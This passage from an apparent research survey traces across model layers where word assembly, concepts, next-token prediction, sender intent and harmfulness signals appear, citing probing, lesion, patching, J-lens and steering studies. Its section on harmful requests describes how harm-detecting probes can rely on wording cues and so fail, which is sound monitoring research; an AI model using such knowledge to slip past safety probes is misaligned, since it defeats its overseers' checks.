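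The simple progression also did not hold in a larger model. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12–16 and 25–33. The double peak was clearest in what attention and the feed-forward networks added at each layer. It appeared in all four of the larger model's experiments on relations and analogies, but in no experiment on the small model. Bogdan attributes the change to scale, but the comparison involves only two models, and the larger one had also gone through instruction tuning. Both peaks lie in the first 41 percent of the model's layers, and anyone who assumed there was only one peak and stopped searching at the first would miss the second.

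The strongest evidence that early layers matter for meaning comes from damaging models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from the study of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. In five models of about one billion parameters, they set part or all of one weight matrix in one layer to zero, then ran the model on a fixed set of prompts. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms, with a scheme they had earlier validated against human experts.

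Several semantic symptoms (unclear meaning, invented words, and wrong words with a related sense) appeared mainly when the first half of the model was damaged. Three grammatical symptoms (missing word endings, missing function words such as "the", and short, simplified sentences) peaked with damage to the very earliest layers. False starts and errors resembling slips of pronunciation peaked with damage at around 60 percent of the model's depth. Damage beyond about 70 percent had almost no effect on any symptom.

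The order of grammar and meaning roughly agrees with the BERT studies, but both appear in lower layers than most probes would suggest. One reason is that probes find where information is readable, while lesions find where the model cannot do without the damaged part. The damage can also put the model into states unlike any in training, as Ramp Labs' pushes on early layers can, so Roll and colleagues treat their results as a stress test. They also scale the depth profiles separately for each symptom, so the profiles show where a symptom peaks but not how common it is.

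The pattern may not carry over to larger models. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and symptoms appeared only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. They did not repeat the full survey of depths at that size. The lesion evidence therefore doesn't show that any one layer is indispensable for grammar or meaning in models with 7 billion parameters or more, which include most of the models that engineers steer.

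## At what depth does a model move from word forms to concepts, and then to the next token?

In the common account, a model's vectors mostly reflect the words on the page in early layers, then what the text is about, and near the end the token the model will produce next. If both changes were abrupt and happened at the same relative depth in every model, an engineer would know roughly where to intervene. Probes for single properties such as tense or coreference are a poor guide to where these changes happen, because probe accuracy varies with depth differently for each property. Other experiments look for changes in how the model works as a whole.

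### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues removed one layer at a time from four GPT-2 models and four models from Pythia, a family of open research models. When layer $\ell$ is missing, the vector passes on unchanged, so $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}$. They also swapped neighbouring layers, running layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$. They then compared the altered model's next-token probabilities, $q$, with the original model's, $p$:

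$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The altered models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers kept more. The main exception was deleting the first layer, which made the models spread probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions changed little. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that what some neighbouring layers compute doesn't depend on their order.

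Not every layer seems to need the finished output of the one before it. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so when one is removed, later layers still receive most of their usual input. Lad and colleagues suspect that the stack behaves partly like a collection of shorter networks running in parallel. However, they tested the models on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict, so a layer that matters only for difficult reasoning could look dispensable.

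### The four-stage hypothesis

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and findings from earlier papers to propose the four stages mentioned at the start, each with its own distinguishing features.

| Stage | Proposed role | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Deletion and swapping are catastrophic; attention goes mostly to the last few tokens |
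| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Probes improve and patching has larger effects, but the logit lens gets little closer to the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Feed-forward networks contribute more; "prediction neurons" appear |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that only add noise | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons |

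A neuron here is a single unit of a feed-forward network. Prediction neurons raise the probability of particular tokens, and suppression neurons lower it. "Ensembling" is the idea that many neurons contribute to the prediction of the next token, so losing a few of them changes the prediction little.

The third stage begins about halfway through the model. Before that, the logit lens shows very little progress towards the final prediction, even though probes for features such as place and time improve quickly. This is the study's best evidence for a stretch of layers that builds up content without yet predicting the next token.

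The evidence for the first two stages is less direct. Deleting the first layer has a catastrophic effect, which shows that the model needs this layer but not that the layer joins tokens. Lad and colleagues treat it as an extension of the embedding and rely largely on earlier work to explain what happens next. They also warn that all four stages overlap.

### How early does a model assemble words?

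Busigin and Pinter (2026) later tested the first stage directly in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token and split them into pieces, so "poor" became "po" and "or", and "error" became "err" and "or". Near the end of the model, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) but only 0.48 for "error", so the model had largely failed to put "error" back together.

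Words with higher similarity were also more likely to lead to the same top prediction whether split or intact. The two versions' top predictions matched 78 percent of the time for the fifth of words with the highest similarity and 24 percent of the time for the lowest fifth.

Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching to find where the model assembles a word from its pieces. They ran "err" + "or" but replaced one component's output at "or" with its output from the run on "po" + "or". The last piece is the same in both runs, so whatever the patch transfers must come from the first piece. Patching one layer's attention output moved the result 53 percent of the way towards "poor", more than patching any other single component.

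This is the second of 32 layers, labeled "Layer 1" because the numbering starts at zero. Another experiment used pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, the attention patch closed 1 percent of the gap, while patching the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53 percent. Attention therefore brings a signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

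Layer 1 contributes the most, but other layers contribute too. Disabling the feed-forward network in the layer before it did about as much damage as disabling the one in layer 1. When Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream instead of one component, they had to patch at the third layer to close 80 percent of the gap for words split into two pieces, and at the seventh for words split into six.

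The depth also varies with how the model encodes position. In twelve models from eight families, assembly took 1 to 5 layers if the model used rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. It took 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does. Model size and number of layers did not explain the difference. Busigin and Pinter suggest that relative positions let attention find the previous token in one step, but they have not tested this.

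Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied the same Llama model in *From Tokens to Words* and found complete words in considerably deeper layers. They took words that the model always reads in several pieces, copied the vector at the last piece, and inserted it into a prompt asking the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the right word in 64 percent of cases. For about 23 percent of the words, no layer's vector worked. They also artificially split words and checked whether the vector at the last piece was closest to the intact word's starting vector. The matches became accurate from layer 8, and accuracy peaked at more than 80 percent at layer 15.

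These depths are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Busigin and Pinter use patching to find the layer at which a word's last piece has received enough information for later layers to finish the word, while Kaplan and colleagues test for the layer at which the vector already resembles the finished word. The same model can therefore seem to assemble words at the second layer or the fifteenth, depending on the test. The patching results cover only words that have a single-token version, which excludes most rare words and technical terms.

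### The Jacobian lens

A model can recognise the word "web" without thinking of a spider. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced the J-lens to follow concepts that may appear in neither the prompt nor the next token.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and at later ones. For small changes, a matrix of partial derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes the effect. The J-lens averages this matrix over source positions, all current and later target positions $t'$, and a collection of 1,000 text passages:

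$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The result is one fixed matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above it. The lens then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging cancels effects that depend on one passage and keeps those that hold across many. The words near the top of the list are therefore those the activation tends to make the model output at some point, though not necessarily next.

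In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the top token was "edly", the piece the model had to write next.

The lens also reveals intermediate steps that affect the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, the same kind of swap changed the answer as expected in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

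*J-Space* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face, shows that the choice of lens can change the depth at which a concept appears. It applied both lenses to a similar spider prompt in Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. The difference is about 15 percent of the model's depth, though it comes from a single prompt.

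### Three regions in Claude

Anthropic's researchers labelled layers by percentage of the model's depth, so labels such as L38 and L92 are not layer numbers. L38 is a little over a third of the way through the model. The researchers examined 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so neighbouring measurements are about four percentage points apart.

To look for regions, they compared the J-lens directions at every pair of layers, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, it starts from a table of how similar the directions are to each other. If $K$ and $M$ are the tables for two layers,

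$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,M)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(M,M)}}$$

where HSIC measures how closely two tables vary together. The comparison gave three blocks, covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch, and a short stretch at the end. The researchers call them the sensory, workspace and motor regions. "Workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many different processes at once.

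Four statistics place the boundaries more precisely. One is how often the lens's top words include the token the model actually predicts next. It is near zero in most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few. Another is the excess kurtosis of the lens's scores, which is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest of the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

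Here $x$ is a token's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Kurtosis stays near zero for about the first third of the model's depth, then rises, and falls again near the end.

The researchers also measured whether the same word stays at the top of the list from one position to the next, compared with shuffled positions. It does so mainly in the middle layers, which suggests that their content lasts over several tokens. They also calculated how many dimensions the J-lens directions occupy. These directions occupy a small part of the available space in the early layers and spread out sharply at about the same depth where the other measures change.

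The researchers use these measurements to place the workspace between about L38 and L92. The four statistics agree, but they are not fully independent, because they all use the same matrices $J_\ell$. If the lens works badly in early layers, all four could make those layers look empty.

### A test with blended country names

To check the first boundary without the lens, the researchers gave the model ambiguous input. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the starting vectors for two countries, $e_A$ and $e_B$:

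$$e_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and moved $\alpha$ gradually from 0 to 1. At each layer, they then measured how far the activation had moved from the one for pure B towards the one for pure A:

$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell^{(\alpha)} - h_\ell^{(0)}\big)^{\top}\big(h_\ell^{(1)} - h_\ell^{(0)}\big)}{\big\lVert h_\ell^{(1)} - h_\ell^{(0)}\big\rVert^2}$$

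In early layers, this share rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a half-and-half mixture gave an activation about halfway between the two countries. From around layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at some value of $\alpha$, so the activation in effect represented one country rather than a blend.

This is the strongest evidence for the first boundary, because the measurement doesn't depend on the J-lens and the change comes at the same depth. The boundary is gradual, however. The range of $\alpha$ over which the share goes from 10 to 90 percent shrank steeply between about L21 and L42, a fifth of the model's depth. Halfway through the model, the part of the activation that the lens can read had mostly settled on one country, while the rest was often still in between.

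The test also covers only one kind of word, and the model never receives a mixture of two starting vectors in normal use. The test shows when the model identifies which country the sentence names, which may not be when it identifies what the sentence is about.

### How firm are the regions?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls its placement of the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc", because Anthropic's researchers drew it after looking at the statistics and have no principled definition of what separates workspace content from preparation for the next token. The paper also acknowledges that in some models the transitions are more gradual and the middle block contains smaller blocks, and that measuring only 25 layers makes the changes look more abrupt than they are.

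They leave open whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form the lens cannot read. The second possibility is plausible because $J_\ell$ replaces all later layers with one linear step, which in early layers has to approximate most of the model. The logit lens and a trained alternative, the tuned lens, gave no meaningful readings there either. But Bogdan's probes read features such as edibility within the first quarter of a Llama model. If Claude resembles that model, its early layers encode meaning even though they contain nothing the lens can read.

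An unfinished replication on the base version of Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, raises a further objection. It found the same three blocks, with the first boundary at layer 25, but attributes the uniformity of the early block to how CKA weighs the lens directions. The calculation treats every vocabulary token as equally important. The strongest directions in the early layers shift a huge number of tokens, many of them rare, by tiny amounts. These layers then look alike because of shifts that have almost no effect on what the model writes. A measure based on changes in the output probabilities gives such shifts little weight.

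Outsiders can't repeat this analysis on Claude because its weights are not public. If the objection also applies to Claude, it undermines the claim that the early layers form one distinct region, but it doesn't affect the test with country names. So there is good evidence that something changes about a third of the way through the Claude models, but weaker evidence that the layers before that point all work in one way and the layers after it all work in another.

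### What the middle layers carry besides concepts

Even within the workspace region, the lens can read only a small part of the activation. At any position, about 25 J-lens directions are active above chance. Together they explain at most about 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network, was also used to split the activations into many simpler features. The features that did not line up with the J-lens directions mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

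To find out what the readable part does, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten strongest J-lens directions, at every position and over a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its choice of output. The model still wrote fluently and kept its scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given passage. Accuracy on two-step reasoning problems fell to near zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers. Scores on translation, summaries and analogies also fell, to well below those of the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5.

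Similarly, on mathematics problems, suppression did much less harm when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Written steps seem to replace some of the work the model would otherwise do internally.

A model can also process the same fact through two pathways in the same layers. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Results were similar across eight passages. Editing "the language" at a middle layer may therefore change what the model says about the text without changing the language it writes in.

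The readable part is small but has a disproportionate effect. For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a direction for the unspoken middle step from average activations, without using the lens. They then split it into a part the lens can read and a much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when they also stopped the remainder from influencing the readable part.

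The structure of the model may help explain this. The researchers fed single directions $v$ into the next layer's feed-forward network (FF) and compared the size of its output with that for random directions $r$:

$$\mathrm{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{FF}_{\ell+1}(v) \rVert}{\mathrm{median}_r\,\lVert \mathrm{FF}_{\ell+1}(r) \rVert}$$

The gain for J-lens directions was about 1 before the workspace region, rose to about 10 within it and fell again in the final layers. The gain for directions that individual neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout. Some amplification is expected because the J-lens picks out directions with a consistent effect on the output. Each direction was also tested alone, whereas a real activation contains many at once, so the tenfold figure is only a rough guide to the gain in normal use.

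### Abstract rules in open models

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the middle layers of open models, mainly Qwen3, using short sequences that follow a pattern. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share the pattern ABBA but no words. The researchers trained a probe to recognise the pattern in sequences from one vocabulary and tested it on sequences from another, so it could not succeed by memorising words.

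Instead of the whole residual stream, the probe read only what a layer had added to it:

$$\Delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

High accuracy at a layer therefore means that the layer itself wrote information about the pattern, though an earlier layer may have written the same information.

The probe identified the patterns most accurately in the middle layers. Over the same range, a similar probe became worse at identifying the current word, and the model's representations of sequences with the same pattern but different words became more alike. These results fit well with a shift from words to relations across a band of layers.

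Zhang and colleagues then looked for the components behind the shift. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and the researchers scored each head by whether it carried information jointly with other heads or mostly duplicated theirs. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the heads that combined information were most common in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing such heads reduced accuracy more than removing heads at random, and removing the duplicating heads reduced it least. These results support a special role for the combining heads, but the score is based only on the size of a head's output at each token, which is not enough to establish that these heads process abstract rules.

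The measurement again affects how sharp the band looks. When Zhang and colleagues calculated layer scores from the feed-forward networks alone, the scores changed gradually along the stack. When they added attention, a more distinct middle band appeared.

The study also shows why intrinsic dimension is an unreliable marker of abstraction. Zhang and colleagues found that it fell in the middle layers, whereas the work on an "abstraction phase" described earlier found that it rose. The two used different samples: the first collected vectors while a model was writing out solutions to mathematics problems, and the second compared vectors from many separate texts. A peak or dip in intrinsic dimension cannot locate the change from words to concepts unless it is clear which vectors it was calculated from.

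### When does the next token take over?

Estimates of where a model moves from concepts to the next token range from the halfway point to the last tenth of the model. Haim and McNamee (2026) give an estimate between these in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from May is", covering all 144 combinations of month and interval.

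Haim and McNamee tried to change the answer in two ways. They shifted the activation at the word "May" towards the average activation for another starting month, or shifted the activation at the last token towards the average for prompts with a different answer. Changes at the starting month had the most effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changes at the last token in the last third. The pattern was similar in all three models, and they call the transition sharp.

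The two changes act at different positions, which offers a simpler explanation for the sharpness. Attention has to carry the month from "May" to the end of the prompt. After that, changing "May" is too late to affect the answer, whatever the remaining layers do. The experiment gives good evidence of when this happens in a short arithmetic task, but it doesn't show that the whole model switches from understanding to prediction at that depth.

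Lad and colleagues find that the turn towards prediction begins at about the halfway point, while the Anthropic researchers end the workspace at L92. These depths differ partly because Lad and colleagues mark where the prediction starts to form, while the Anthropic researchers mark where it dominates. The tools also differ. Lad and colleagues followed the prediction with the logit lens, while the Anthropic researchers used the J-lens. Through most of the layers, the J-lens matches the model's next-token prediction less well than the logit lens does, because it also favours words the model might say later. The J-lens would therefore tend to place the transition later, even in the same model.

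The depth also depends on how much computation the prompt requires. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first at around L71 and 42 about eight points later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. In a prompt with fewer steps, the answer could appear much earlier.

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a concept can play different roles at different depths within the middle region. The researchers gave the model 63 prompts that hint at something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction between L75 and L92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it between L38 and L54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France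 when asked for the country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one.

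## Which layers carry intent?

Researchers use "intent" to mean three things: the sender's purpose, the harmfulness of a request, and the model's next action. Intent is commonly said to become available after meaning, in the middle and later layers. Researchers have tested this for all three and reached different answers, partly because some look for the layer where a probe can detect the intent and others look for the layer where it starts to affect the output.

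### What the sender wants

Few studies trace communicative intent through the layers, and Kwon's is the main one. In its pair of messages about a birdhouse, only the openings differ. One begins "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one", and the other begins "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish". Kwon combined 60 objects with eight wordings of each intent to make 120 messages, then ran them through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers.

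The probe read the vector at the last position before the reply. The tokens there are the same in both messages, so any difference between the vectors must have come from the opening sentence through attention. The probe could still succeed by learning that "proud" goes with recognition, so Kwon trained it on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48 on this test, no better than guessing.

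The probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24, and stayed at 0.98 or above through the last layer. Kwon also ran a deliberately leaky version, with telltale words in the openings and no new wordings in the test. In that version, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer. Someone who ran only that version would conclude that the first layers already represent the sender's intent.

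The word-count baseline is also limited because it treats "flaws" and "mistakes" as unrelated words, whereas a language model gives words with similar meanings similar vectors from the start. A probe could therefore recognise a new wording by its vocabulary, which may account for some of the 0.74 accuracy at layer 6. It doesn't explain as well why accuracy keeps rising until layer 24.

In these messages, the sender more or less states the intent. In a harder version, the sender mentions only that the object is a birthday present for their mother, or that it is going into a portfolio. Probes classified the intent with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.95 in six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts. Accuracy was lower, at 0.71 to 0.86, when probes classified whether someone describing a difficulty wanted support or practical help, compared with 0.57 for word counts. The layer-by-layer scores come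 from the version in which the sender more or less states the intent, so they don't show at what depth a model infers an unstated purpose.

### Where the sender's intent changes the reply

Without steering, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct respected the wish for recognition in 65 percent of 60 messages. Kwon first tried to raise this share with the usual steering method, a difference of means, at layer 24, where the probe had perfect accuracy. This failed, and stronger steering tended to produce more unrequested feedback.

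Kwon then used the probe's own weight vector $w$ as the direction, and tried other layers:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + c\, n_\ell\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $n_\ell$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength. At layer 30, the model respected the wish in 82 percent of messages with $c = 0.5$ and in 98 percent with $c = 1$. Larger values of $c$ made the text incoherent. An explicit instruction in the prompt reached 93 percent, so steering worked about as well as prompting.

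The successful attempt changed both the direction and the layer, so it cannot show which change mattered. Kwon says the study did not test the probe direction at layer 24 or the difference of means at layer 30. However, a later experiment in the same study steered two models at several depths, apparently using the probe direction each time.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Probe accuracy | Wish respected after steering |
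|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (65% unsteered) | 11 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 60% |
| | 24 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 67% |
| | 28 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 100% |
| | 33 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (57% unsteered) | 10 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 77% |
| | 14 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 83% |
| | 21 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 85% |
| | 27 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 87% |

If the experiment did use the probe direction at layer 24, changing only the direction was not enough in the Qwen model, and the layer mattered. The difference of means might still have worked at layer 30.

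The gap between reading and steering is clear in the Qwen model but much less clear in Llama, where steering at layer 10 already raised the rate from 57 to 77 percent. Kwon doesn't count this as a recovery because the confidence intervals overlap, but requiring them not to overlap is a demanding standard with only 60 messages. From layer 14 to layer 27, the choice of layer made almost no difference.

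The layer that Kwon's search selected also varied across six models, from 0.57 of the depth in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.85 in Qwen2.5-14B. Three of the six, including the 14B model, already respected the wish in 82 to 93 percent of cases, so steering could add little and their results provide little evidence about the best depth. In the other three, the selected layers were at 0.57 (Qwen2.5-7B), 0.59 and 0.83 (Qwen2.5-3B). The two Qwen models belong to the same family, so size and family alone don't reliably predict the best depth.

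It is also unclear how specifically the vector acts on intent. When senders asked for blunt criticism, the same push cut the share of replies with feedback from 77 to 7 percent in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 percent in another. Kwon argues that the vector is not just a switch for feedback, because it is nearly perpendicular to a direction computed from replies with and without feedback. But a random push of the same size could have almost as large an effect. In a test on 24 messages, pushing Qwen2.5-3B towards evaluation produced 14 more replies with feedback than pushing it towards recognition. The largest difference among 48 random directions was 13. Most random directions had a much smaller effect, so the learned direction matters, but for the choice between support and help it was not reliably better than random ones.

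### Harmful requests

Studies of harmful requests disagree more sharply about depth. Most report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, describe a signal that grows with depth. At each layer, they found the direction $v_\ell$ that best separates harmful from harmless prompts at the last token. They then measured how closely a prompt's vector lines up with it:

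$$p_\ell = \frac{h_\ell^\top v_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert\, \lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

For harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this value stays near zero until about layer 8 and then rises to 0.4 or more at layer 32. For harmless prompts, it shows no steady rise. Three other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The layer where the rise began also varied with the kind of harm, from about layer 7 for prompts written to get around a model's safeguards to about layer 19 for social stereotypes.

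By contrast, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) found in *Learning to Stay Safe* that probes on early layers already reached an AUROC of about 0.9, as did probes on the final layers. Their models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the disagreement. The most informative layers differed between model families, and Goel et al. combined scores from many layers.

The two results are compatible because $p_\ell$ measures the size of the signal, not how well it separates the prompts. If every harmful prompt scored 0.02 and every harmless one −0.02, the curve would look flat, yet a probe could separate them perfectly. A value near zero at layer 5 therefore doesn't mean the layer lacks the information.

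Results also depend on where in the prompt the researcher reads the vector. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) studied 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The main analysis took each vector component's highest value across the prompt, so a single revealing word could influence the result wherever it appeared. In three of four model families, AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onward. When the researcher reads only the last token, attention must first carry the evidence there.

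Changing the reading method also changed the best layer. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best layer was 7 when using the highest values and 11 when using the last token. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it was 20 and 12, respectively. Even at the same layer, the two methods gave directions about 73 degrees apart, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. An engineer who takes a "harm direction" from one method cannot assume that it matches a direction from another study.

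The fourth family, Qwen2.5, still carried the signal between layers 2 and 20 of 24, but the usual scoring method detected it less reliably there. When Llorente-Saguer used that method, which scores prompts by their position along a single direction, AUROC fell below 0.80. It stayed above 0.95 with a score based on the angle between vectors.

### Recognition and response

A model can encode that a request is harmful well before it determines its response. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) reports a probe that detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16 of a 32-layer model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Later layers still affected whether the model refused. Llorente-Saguer's detectors were almost equally accurate on ordinary models and on versions that no longer refuse, which suggests that encoding harmfulness doesn't depend on refusal.

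Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked for the layers that affect the output, in six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that differed in only a few words. They then patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and calculated an indirect effect:

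$$\mathrm{IE} = \lVert P_{\mathrm{harmful}} - P_{\mathrm{harmless}} \rVert_1 - \lVert P_{\mathrm{patched}} - P_{\mathrm{harmless}} \rVert_1$$

Each $P$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token. A positive effect means the patch moved the model's prediction closer to its prediction for the harmless prompt. The effect was close to zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative at the last layer.

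These layer scores are hard to interpret. Ganguli and Moraffah describe the patch as replacing all the activations at a layer. If it did, later layers would receive nothing from the harmful prompt, so the output would match the harmless run and every layer would get the same, maximum score. The scores they report must therefore come from a partial replacement.

Their tests of individual components avoid this problem because they replace only the output of attention or of a feed-forward network. In those tests, the positive effect came mostly from feed-forward networks in the late layers. But the measure covers only the next token, which the late layers prepare, so a middle layer could influence the rest of the reply without scoring highly.

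### How much of the early signal is wording?

Collections of harmful and harmless prompts often differ in more than harm. In the data that Llorente-Saguer used to find the directions, every harmful prompt ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark separated them with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before the analysis. Otherwise, a classifier could have separated the prompts using any layer of any model, even if that layer didn't represent harm.

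Other differences are harder to remove. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that such probes mainly learn the phrasing of instructions and certain trigger words. In one set of comparisons, controlling for these patterns lowered accuracy by 63 to 81 percentage points. Most of a probe's nearly perfect accuracy on the original prompts could therefore come from their style.

Wording alone probably doesn't explain the early layers' scores. A third of the harmless prompts in Llorente-Saguer's evaluation were chosen because they superficially resemble harmful ones, so a simple list of alarming words would do badly on them. The early layers of three model families still scored above 0.92. But the other two thirds of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in topic and style as well as in harm.

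Kwon's leaky version produced high accuracy from the first layers onward by design. For harmful requests, the same pattern is good evidence that early layers contain cues that correlate with harm, but poor evidence that they represent harm itself, and even weaker evidence that they represent the sender's purpose.

### Features for syntax and intent in a search model

A probe finds only the property that the researcher trains it to find. A sparse autoencoder instead learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, which researchers can then try to name. It computes

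$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets all but the largest values to zero, $z$ lists the features and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector.

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*, trained an autoencoder on each layer of models that turn search queries into vectors. They compared short queries with versions that had helpful text added and selected the 1,000 features that responded most consistently to the addition. GPT-5.5 described and labelled these features, and three experts checked the labels.

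In the early layers, features for syntax and expected answer format made up more than 80 percent of the selected features. In the late layers, syntax features fell to about 23 percent, while entity and intent features increased substantially. This order matches the common account, but "intent" here means the goal of a search. For example, one intent feature responds to words such as "average", "cost" and "price", so it marks a request for a quantity but doesn't indicate why the person wants to know it.

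The count also covers only features that react to added text. Most of these are in the early and middle layers, so the percentages for the late layers are based on fewer features. These models produce a vector for searching instead of a next token, so their late layers may work differently from a chatbot's.

### What the model is about to do

Researchers can use rhyming verse to test whether a model prepares its output in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and let them write the second, which might end in "night". They trained probes to predict that final word from the vector at the line break, about eight tokens before the model writes it. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyme clearly better from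 the line break than from the first word of the new line.

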